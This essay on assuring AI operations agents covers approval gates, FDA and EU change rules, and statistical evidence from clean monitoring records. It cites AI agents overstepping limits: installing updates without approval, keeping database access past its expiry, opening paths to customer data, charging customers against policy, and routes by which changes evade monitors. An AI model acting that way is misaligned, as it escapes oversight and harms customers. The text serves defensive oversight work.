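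Officials are also starting to use AI themselves. *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (Lawrence, 2026) describes an Army plan to have AI vet vendors' code in an isolated environment before the code joins the network. Carroll proposes that once a system meets the critical controls, programmes should replace the rest of the checklist with AI agents that continuously attack the system to find weaknesses. Unlike a checklist, this would test what an attacker can do, and it might ease the shortage of experts. But Carroll warns that people may trust the AI's findings too readily.

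All these schemes mainly check configurations and known vulnerabilities. The cATO criteria also include log analysis and monitoring for intruders' behaviour, but neither they nor FedRAMP's indicators set rules for the order and timing of an authorized agent's actions. Installing update 18 without approval broke R1, but if the update repaired a known flaw, the vulnerability count on the dashboard would have fallen.

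R3 has a different problem. The agent's database access should have ended at 10:02 but lasted until 10:40. A program that inspects current permissions once every three days, at a random time, has about a 0.9% chance (38 ÷ 4,320) of running during those 38 minutes. Checking more often would help, but a monitor that receives each grant and revocation can detect the problem without depending on the timing of a check.

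A team could add such rules without waiting for a new scheme. Applicants for a cATO already have to describe every control gate, including what opens and closes it, and agree on thresholds that trigger a review. R1 could be a gate, as long as the agent could not change production outside the pipeline. A breach of R3 could trigger a review.

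## How do regulators approve products that will keep changing?

A cATO covers a team and its way of releasing software. Regulators of medical devices, aircraft and cars approve a product, so they have to decide how much it can change before the approval no longer applies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a manufacturer's planned changes in advance. The EU's AI Act defines which changes require a new assessment. Aviation authorities expect developers to freeze a learned component before approval and then monitor it in service. The owner of an operations agent can borrow from all three approaches, although none was designed for such agents.

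### Approving the changes in advance

A manufacturer that retrains a diagnostic model normally needs a new FDA submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, it can request authorization once for a set of future changes. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts of a plan for AI devices. FDA kept all three when it reissued the guidance in August 2025.

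- The description of modifications lists each planned change. It states whether software or a person will apply the change, whether every device gets it or only some, and how often to expect updates.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It includes acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately and of all the changes together.

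A change falls within the plan only if the description lists it and the manufacturer follows the protocol. This condition has nearly the same form as R1: G(release(*c*) → (listed(*c*) ∧ O validated(*c*))), for every change *c*. If a change fails its acceptance criteria for reasons the manufacturer can't resolve, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the change. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules, which usually require a new submission.

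FDA illustrates the boundary with invented devices, including these three.

| Device | Inside the plan | Outside the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Software that detects when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Software that analyses skin lesions | Use on two more smartphones whose cameras meet the plan's minimum specification | Use with a thermographic camera; a version for patients |
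| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for a group of patients, tested as the protocol prescribes | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |

The ventilator case matters most for automating the check. The change was on the list, but the manufacturer had tested it the wrong way. A monitor that receives only "validated" would let the change through, so the event also has to identify the test protocol.

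To guard against gradual decline, the guidance also recommends comparing each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version. Suppose a device starts with a sensitivity of 95%, and an update may lose at most two percentage points. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the one before, five updates could bring sensitivity down to 85%. Comparing each version with the original too would keep it at 93% or above, apart from statistical error. The owner of an operations agent should do the same when the supplier replaces the model, and keep the test results of the version the reviewers approved.

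Changes made under the plan must preserve the device's intended use, and changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission. The operations agent needs a similar restriction, because if it could add entries to its own list of permitted changes, it could authorise any change.

### Few manufacturers use the plans

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) has the best available figures, as reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Of 794 AI devices that FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had a predetermined change control plan. Public documents reported a list of modifications for 90% of the plans but an impact assessment for only 72%. The missing assessments may well be in the confidential submissions, which hospitals can't read.

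Dabek and colleagues conclude that unidentified barriers keep use of the plans low. Use may be low partly because plans are optional and because adding one to a device already on the market will probably require a new submission, as officials explained in a webinar on FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025). The guidance covers devices that keep learning on their own, and FDA suggests that manufacturers set guardrails for automatic updates. But in late 2024 an FDA official said the agency had not yet authorized any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive.

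These figures measure how often manufacturers use plans, not whether patients do better. The evidence on outcomes is limited to single cases, such as Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update that Fibresolve's manufacturer made under a plan. The new version had to meet the original's targets for sensitivity and specificity, and the manufacturer also checked that it did no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. The case illustrates the method well, but it involved a single diagnostic model whose answers can be checked.

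### Defining the change that ends an approval

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk AI system must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, and again after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

For systems that continue to learn, the Act makes an exception similar to the FDA's plans. Changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the documentation of these changes must be.

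The missing detail would matter for an agent that keeps notes on its work. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, such notes led a coding agent to refuse far fewer harmful requests. A provider might have written "the agent learns from completed tasks" in the documentation, which covers the notes but not the fall in refusals. The exception covers changes in performance only if the provider determined them in advance, so the better reading is that a vague sentence isn't enough. A provider could instead promise that refusals will stay above 98% on a fixed test and that the agent will discard any notes that push them lower.

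Another difficulty is that the definition concerns changes to the AI system. When the operations agent opened a network port and gave a backup job access to the customer database, its model, instructions and tools stayed the same. Under a narrow reading, this would not count as a modification, although the reviewers' risk assessment no longer held. An owner who borrows the EU test should therefore define the approved system to include everything the agent can reach.

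After the sale, the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's lifetime, under a written plan, and to report serious incidents. Providers must also build these systems to log events automatically, partly to help identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification. Incident reports alone would miss gradual degradation. *AEGIS*, which proposes a monitoring scheme for medical AI, notes that FDA's database of adverse events can't capture it because a gradual decline is not a reportable event. Each missed diagnosis looks like an ordinary error, and only repeated measurement shows that they are becoming more frequent.

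The main obligations don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and migration, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in regulated products. An agent that patches a shop's web servers would probably not count as high-risk, but one that acts as a safety component of critical digital infrastructure could.

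A strict trigger also discourages manufacturers from updating their models. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* notes that the cost of a new assessment often leads them to sell devices whose model never changes. The proposed reform would add change control plans to the EU's medical device rules as well.

### Freezing the component and watching it in service

Aviation authorities are starting with AI that doesn't change in use. The 2024 concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval, and leaves learning in service for later. EASA also asks applicants to decide which data to record so that they can keep assessing safety during operation. In its 2024 roadmap, the US Federal Aviation Administration likewise separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed, from "learning"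 AI, which keeps changing, and proposes to gain experience with the fixed kind first.

Rules for cars combine approval of a fixed version with duties after the sale. Under UN Regulation 156, a manufacturer must determine before each software update whether it affects an approved system. If it does, the manufacturer may need to have the approval extended. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents on the road and report critical ones to the approval authority. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed on broader rules for automated driving, which make in-service monitoring and reporting part of approval, along with a safety case and an audit of the manufacturer's safety management. In the United States, a standing order from the road safety regulator, amended in 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated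 driving.

The operations agent's owner would freeze it by fixing the model version, the instructions and the list of tools, and clearing its memory between tasks. A monitor can compare each of these with the approved version whenever a task starts. The model is the hardest to check because it usually runs on the vendor's computers. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, advises manufacturers in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) to negotiate fixed versions and notice of changes with their model vendors. It also suggests rerunning a fixed set of tests every night to detect unannounced changes.

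Freezing a model works less well for an operations agent than for an aircraft's runway-recognition network, because the agent's own work keeps changing the servers it runs on.

### Sorting the agent's changes

The table applies these ideas to six changes. Its third column is based on the assumptions that the owner has adopted a plan like FDA's and that any unplanned change that affects the risk assessment is substantial.

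| Change | Could a plan list it? | When is a new approval necessary? | Temporal rule at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install a supplier's patch | Yes, for named software and servers | For software outside the list | G(install(*c*) → O tested(*c*)) |
| Switch to a new model version | Yes, with fixed tests and thresholds | If the owner wants different tests or thresholds | G(activate(*v*) → O passed(*v*)) |
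| Keep notes from earlier tasks | Partly, with limits on their measured effect | If the notes are to serve a new purpose | G(load(*n*) → O checked(*n*)) |
| Add a tool | Yes, if its permissions fall within a listed class | If it needs wider permissions | G(use(*t*) → O admitted(*t*)) |
| Create a path to customer data | No, because the reviewers assumed there was none | Always | G(open(*p*) → O approved(*p*)) |
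| Start deciding customers' refunds | No, because this is a new purpose | Always | None that covers every case |

The five formulas have the same form as R1, so a gate can enforce them under the same conditions. For example, "Passed" should come from the test system rather than the agent, and it should identify the model version and the set of tests.

There is no general formula for the last row because a purpose can't be identified from events alone. The agent might use the same database command to repair a faulty record and to grant a refund. The owner can forbid writes to the refunds table, but somebody still has to notice when employees start asking the agent which customers deserve a refund.

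### When nobody can list the changes

The main objection to change control plans is that they cover only what a manufacturer can foresee. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* says that foreseeing changes is often impossible for innovative AI devices. It is much harder for an agent that chooses its own steps. In January, nobody could have listed the forty updates and the new network port that the operations agent had produced by the end of March. The owner couldn't simply write "whatever the task requires" in the plan either. FDA recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan gives no blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted model replacement.

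An owner can list limits on effects without listing the actions. FDA's example of skin lesion software partly does this, since the plan sets a minimum specification for smartphone cameras instead of naming the phones. ASTM's F3269 goes further because it limits the aircraft's behaviour rather than the commands that the untrusted software may choose.

For the operations agent, the list might require that at least one web server stays up, that no temporary privilege lasts longer than 60 minutes, and that no new path to customer data opens without approval. The last limit would have caught the problem that developed by March. Before each change, a trusted program works out which data the agent could reach afterwards. The new port connects two services that hold no customer data, so the gate allows it. If the agent can edit the backup job's script, giving that job access to the database would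 let the agent read the database too, so the gate holds the change until a reviewer approves the path. A plan that listed only types of change might have let it through as routine maintenance.

This reply seems right for effects that a program can recognise, but an approval covers more than those. No program could check compliance with the ban on destructive submissions, which failed to stop the false homicide tip. An owner can replace such a limit with a cruder one, such as "no form goes to an outside website without approval", though this also blocks harmless forms. The owner also needs performance tests like those in FDA's protocols, because an agent could stay within every limit and still do its job badly, for example by installing urgent patches a week late.

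FDA is now considering a way to assess devices whose behaviour is too open-ended to specify. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI, summarised in *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026). FDA would assess a device somewhat as medicine assesses doctors, by testing its competence before use and re-evaluating it periodically afterwards. It would require more evidence for devices that act more independently or whose wrong outputs could do more harm. According to Innolitics, the proposed tests for agents include whether they stop at human checkpoints before irreversible actions, which is again a rule of the same form as R1.

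The paper also asks whether FDA should accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* presents this as a question for discussion, not a policy. Lenz points out that earlier FDA guidance already allowed post-approval data to fill some gaps, but that in practice the agency has been reluctant to make that trade.

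## What does a clean monitoring record prove?

Accepting more uncertainty before approving an agent makes sense only if monitoring reduces it afterwards. Suppose the operations agent completes 10,000 runs without an alarm from the monitor for R1, the rule that forbids production changes without earlier approval. Because R1 is a safety rule, the absence of alarms means only that the monitor found no bad prefix in its record of those runs. The agent may have broken R1 through a route the monitor doesn't cover, or done harm that R1 doesn't forbid.

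*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) shows how much a single check can miss. The benchmark's own scoring marked 231 of 456 recorded runs by a telecom service agent as failures. Adding nineteen policy rules and a test of whether the agent's own findings supported its actions raised the number of flagged runs to 401, and a statistical monitor added six more. Huang does not count the remaining 49 as compliant, because each method detects only the failures it was built to detect. In one run, the agent followed the rule to check a customer's data usage before selling more, found plenty left, and charged for more anyway.

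### From a clean record to a number

Suppose every run has the same unknown probability *p* of violating R1, independently of the others. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

Doctors use the same rule for complications that have not yet occurred. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. After 10,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.03%, or about two violations a week at 1,000 runs a day.

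If the monitor catches only a share *d* of violations, the clean record limits *dp* instead of *p*, so the upper bound on *p* becomes 3/(*dn*). Kekatos and colleagues measured a detection rate of about 72% on one collection of attacks. At that rate, the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.03% ÷ 0.72 ≈ 0.042%.

The bound is an upper limit on the violation rate, not an estimate of it. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such bounds in later calculations can backfire. For example, after 100 clean runs, an owner who treated the 3% bound as an estimate would expect 30 violations in the next 1,000 runs, and might therefore keep a manual process that is more dangerous than the agent.

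### What the formula assumes

The count *n* should include only runs in which the agent could have broken the rule. Huang's rule about reading a phone line's record before restoring service applied in only 83 of the 456 runs. If the operations agent changed production in only 2,000 of its 10,000 runs, the bound for those 2,000 runs is 0.15%. The 0.03% figure still holds for the old mix of tasks, but not if the agent starts changing production in every run.

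Runs must also be independent for the bound to hold. Huang's 456 runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and none broke a rule against making several tool calls in one message. Treating all the runs as independent gives an upper bound of 0.66% on the violation rate, but counting each task once gives 2.6%. Similarly, an agent installing the same patch on 50 servers is closer to one trial than to 50. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) found that when an assessor doubts independence, further failure-free tests can eventually reduce confidence, unless the assessor thinks the system may have no faults at all. Confidence can fall because a long clean streak may mean that the tests keep repeating one another, rather than that the system is reliable.

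Conditions must stay the same too. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) compared the same models on the same tasks with and without a condition called persistence, and found many pairs in which the agent broke a rule only with persistence. A clean record gathered without persistence would have been weak evidence about the runs with it. If the operations agent's 10,000 runs cover ten model versions equally and no evidence carries over between versions, the current version has 1,000 clean runs and a bound of 0.3%. A change to the servers can also reduce the relevant evidence by giving the agent tasks that the old record doesn't represent.

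The detection rate is perhaps the weakest premise, because it depends on the kind of violation. Huang's statistical monitor, trained on failed tasks, detected 161 of 231 failures, or 70%. It detected none of the 30 runs in which the agent restored a line after reading that its contract had ended. An owner who had used 70% as *d* for that rule would have obtained a bound with no basis. When *d* is zero, the formula gives no bound. A new service that bypasses the gate reduces *d* to zero for R1, at least for the installations the service makes.

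An owner can measure *d* by making unapproved changes to a copy of the system through every known route and counting the alarms, though this leaves unknown routes untested. If the monitor catches 72 of 100 changes, its true detection rate for such changes could plausibly be as low as 64%, which raises the bound to about 0.047%.

The log also needs to distinguish a safety monitor's false alarms from the dangers it missed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) reports that logs that record errors without this distinction can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

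### Carrying evidence across a change

After a change, an owner could discard the old record, which wastes evidence, or keep all of it, which assumes the change made no difference. Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which Lorenzo Strigini, Bev Littlewood, Xingyu Zhao and others developed, offers an option between the two.

Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it with the observations. When no failures have been observed, the result depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors can justify a complete one. CBI needs only a partial prior, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is at most *ε*". It then finds the lowest confidence that results from any complete prior consistent with this statement.

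After *n* clean runs, an assessor who began with confidence *θ* in the goal *ε* can claim that the rate is at most *b*, a looser limit, with a confidence of at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ ÷ [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *b*)ⁿ].

This formula's worst case is a system that either just meets the goal or just misses the claimed limit. Among bad systems, those that miss the limit only slightly are the hardest to expose by testing.

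*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to self-driving cars. The claim is that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers do, and the goal is a rate 100 times lower. For the operations agent, the claim is a violation rate of at most 0.03%, and the goal is one violation in a million runs. The table gives the paper's results beside the agent's, which are calculated with the same formulas.

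| Evidence before operation | Fatality-free miles for 95% confidence | Clean agent runs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None (the classical bound) | 275 million | 10,000 |
| 90% confidence in the goal | 69 million | 2,500 |
| 10% confidence in the goal | 476 million | 17,200 |
| New version, certainly no worse than one that passed on the second row | 0 more | 0 more |
| New version, 99% confidence that it is no worse | 19 million more | 680 more |
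| New version, 80% confidence that it is no worse | 170 million more | 6,400 more |

In the last row, the new version needs more runs than the old one did, even though the old one had a clean record. The assessor had 90% confidence in the old version's design, but for the new one has only the weaker belief that it is probably no worse. If the owner can justify 90% confidence in the new version directly, it is better to start again and collect 2,500 runs.

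An owner therefore needs evidence for the "no worse" figure, such as results from running both versions on the same tests. A supplier's announcement that the new model is better on average isn't enough, because the new model may still be more likely to skip approvals. CBI also can't support a claim stricter than the goal, no matter how long the clean record grows.

Old evidence also has diminishing value when only the surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a car that has driven safely in winter and now drives in summer. With 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levelled off as the winter record grew.

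### Rare and severe harms

More serious harms have lower tolerable rates, so a longer clean record is needed to show that a system meets them. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) calculated the testing time for an aircraft system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. One copy of a system that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. Testing takes even longer if the failure probability changes over time.

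*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run for time *t*₀ without failure has a probability of *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) of running for a further time *t* without failure. After 10,000 clean runs, the next 1,000 have a 91% chance of being clean, but the next 10,000 have a 50% chance. A clean record therefore supports predictions about a period shorter than itself, but little beyond that.

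Suppose an agent could delete a company's only copy of its customer records, and the owner wants to show that this happens in fewer than one run in a million. That would take three million clean runs, or more than eight years at 1,000 runs a day. The supplier would replace the model many times in that period. If the true rate were one in 20,000, which is 50 times the owner's limit, there would still be about a 61% chance of seeing no deletions in 10,000 runs.

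Severe harms also tend to require unusual circumstances, which routine runs seldom include, and there may be no written rule against them. Researchers can study rare failures with sampling methods that restart simulated runs from points where trouble is already developing. But Huang notes that the method he considered guarantees only a minimum failure probability, and an owner needs a maximum.

Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and stressed that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit. Faster computers allow much longer simulated tests, but doubts about whether the test program judges results correctly then matter more. They also recommended more attention to evidence that a system has no relevant faults at all. Such evidence is realistic for R1's monitor, which has three states for each update, but not for the language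 model that drives the agent.

### Runtime evidence in an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. In *Runtime Certification* (2008), John Rushby proposed stating its claims as theorems of the form

*A*₁, …, *A*ₙ, *S* ⊢ *R*,

which means that requirement *R* follows from the design *S* and the assumptions *A*₁ to *A*ₙ. The monitors can then check the requirement and as many of the assumptions as possible while the system runs. Rushby intended this to supplement analysis before deployment, not to replace it.

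The monitored rules need to come from the whole system's safety argument because a component can meet its own specification while the system fails. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge gave the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. The backup did not start because the system had not registered both computers as failed. Rushby points out that checking the computers' low-level requirements would not have revealed the problem, since those requirements were faulty. A rule that the pumps must run at least once an hour could have revealed it.

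Some assumptions are hard to monitor. In another incident that year, a Boeing 777's software relied on at most one of its accelerometers being faulty, but two were. Software can't always detect which sensors are faulty. For such cases, Rushby suggests also watching for behaviour that never occurred in testing. This gives earlier warnings but also flags harmless situations that nobody tested.

Later work proposes revising the assurance case during operation. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) would certify a system for particular uses in particular contexts and update the list as evidence arrives. The operations agent might start by patching test servers and later receive permission to patch production at night. According to *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023), such certification "terminates yet starts again" because the surroundings change. *Reconciling Safety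 Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) uses the example of taxiing aircraft to show that an updated risk estimate can exceed its target before anyone has observed harm, so an owner should be ready to suspend a claim before the first violation. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes ReASSURE, a method that identifies the parts of a case affected by an update or a persistent alarm so that engineers don't have to redo all of it.

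Proposals for AI agents extend these ideas. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that a case for an agent should record what authority the agent has, which evidence AI tools produced, which assumptions have changed and which events invalidate the argument. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) proposes runtime assurance contracts, under which several kinds of evidence determine when an agent's authority should change and what fallback applies. Huang's ledger lists each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed, and ties each result to one deployment. The telecom agent broke the ended-contract rule in 30 of the 32 runs where the rule applied. A gate would have refused all 30 actions, so the ledger lists the rule as established for a deployment with the gate, under stated assumptions, but not for the original deployment.

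Most of these are still designs. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds that most monitoring research specifies local safeguards without connecting them to requirements, simulation and records that an auditor could use.

### One claim about R1

The owner might claim that no production change takes effect unless somebody approved that change earlier. The formula for this claim is the full version of R1, G(change(*c*) → O approved(*c*)), for every change *c*. The design *S* is the gate that blocks any change without an approval on record. Most of the argument comes from Ferrando's prevention result, and the evidence has to support that result's assumptions.

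| Assumption | Evidence before release | Evidence during operation | Event that suspends the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every change passes through the gate | A list of all accounts and network routes that reach production | A nightly comparison of installed versions with the log | An installed version missing from the log; a new route that nobody has checked |
| Each approval is genuine and refers to the exact file | Tests with forged and mismatched approvals | A comparison of each file's hash with the approved one | A mismatch after installation; a stolen reviewer's key |
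| The gate refuses unapproved changes and blocks them when it fails | A check of all the monitor's states; tests that crash the gate | An hourly request for a harmless, unapproved change | The gate allows the test request; its program differs from the approved copy |
| Nothing relevant changes between the check and the installation | Tests that force changes at the worst moment | A check that each installation used the approval state current at that moment | An installation that relied on an outdated check |
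| "Change" covers everything the owner means by it | A review of the ways to alter what customers see | Reviews of incidents and new features | A feature that bypasses installation, such as a switch in a settings database |

A year of hourly test requests, all refused, is good evidence that the gate is working but weak evidence that it recognises every unapproved change, because the requests are nearly identical. The 3/*n* rule would put the failure rate below 0.035% for these 8,760 refusals, but that figure applies only to requests like the ones tested. The nightly comparison is more informative because it can find changes that never reached the gate, although it misses any that somebody reverses before it runs.

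Suspending the claim means that the argument no longer supports it, though R1 may not have been broken. The agent should lose its permission to change production until the owner has repaired the argument, but it can keep reading logs. If the nightly comparison finds an unknown version, the owner must also search for earlier changes made by the same route, because the clean record never covered them.

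Switching to a new language model does not suspend the first claim, because none of its five assumptions is about the agent's behaviour. If the owner also claims that the agent requests an unapproved change in fewer than 0.03% of runs, a new model suspends that second claim immediately. The owner then needs either 10,000 new clean runs or good evidence that the new model is no worse than the old one.
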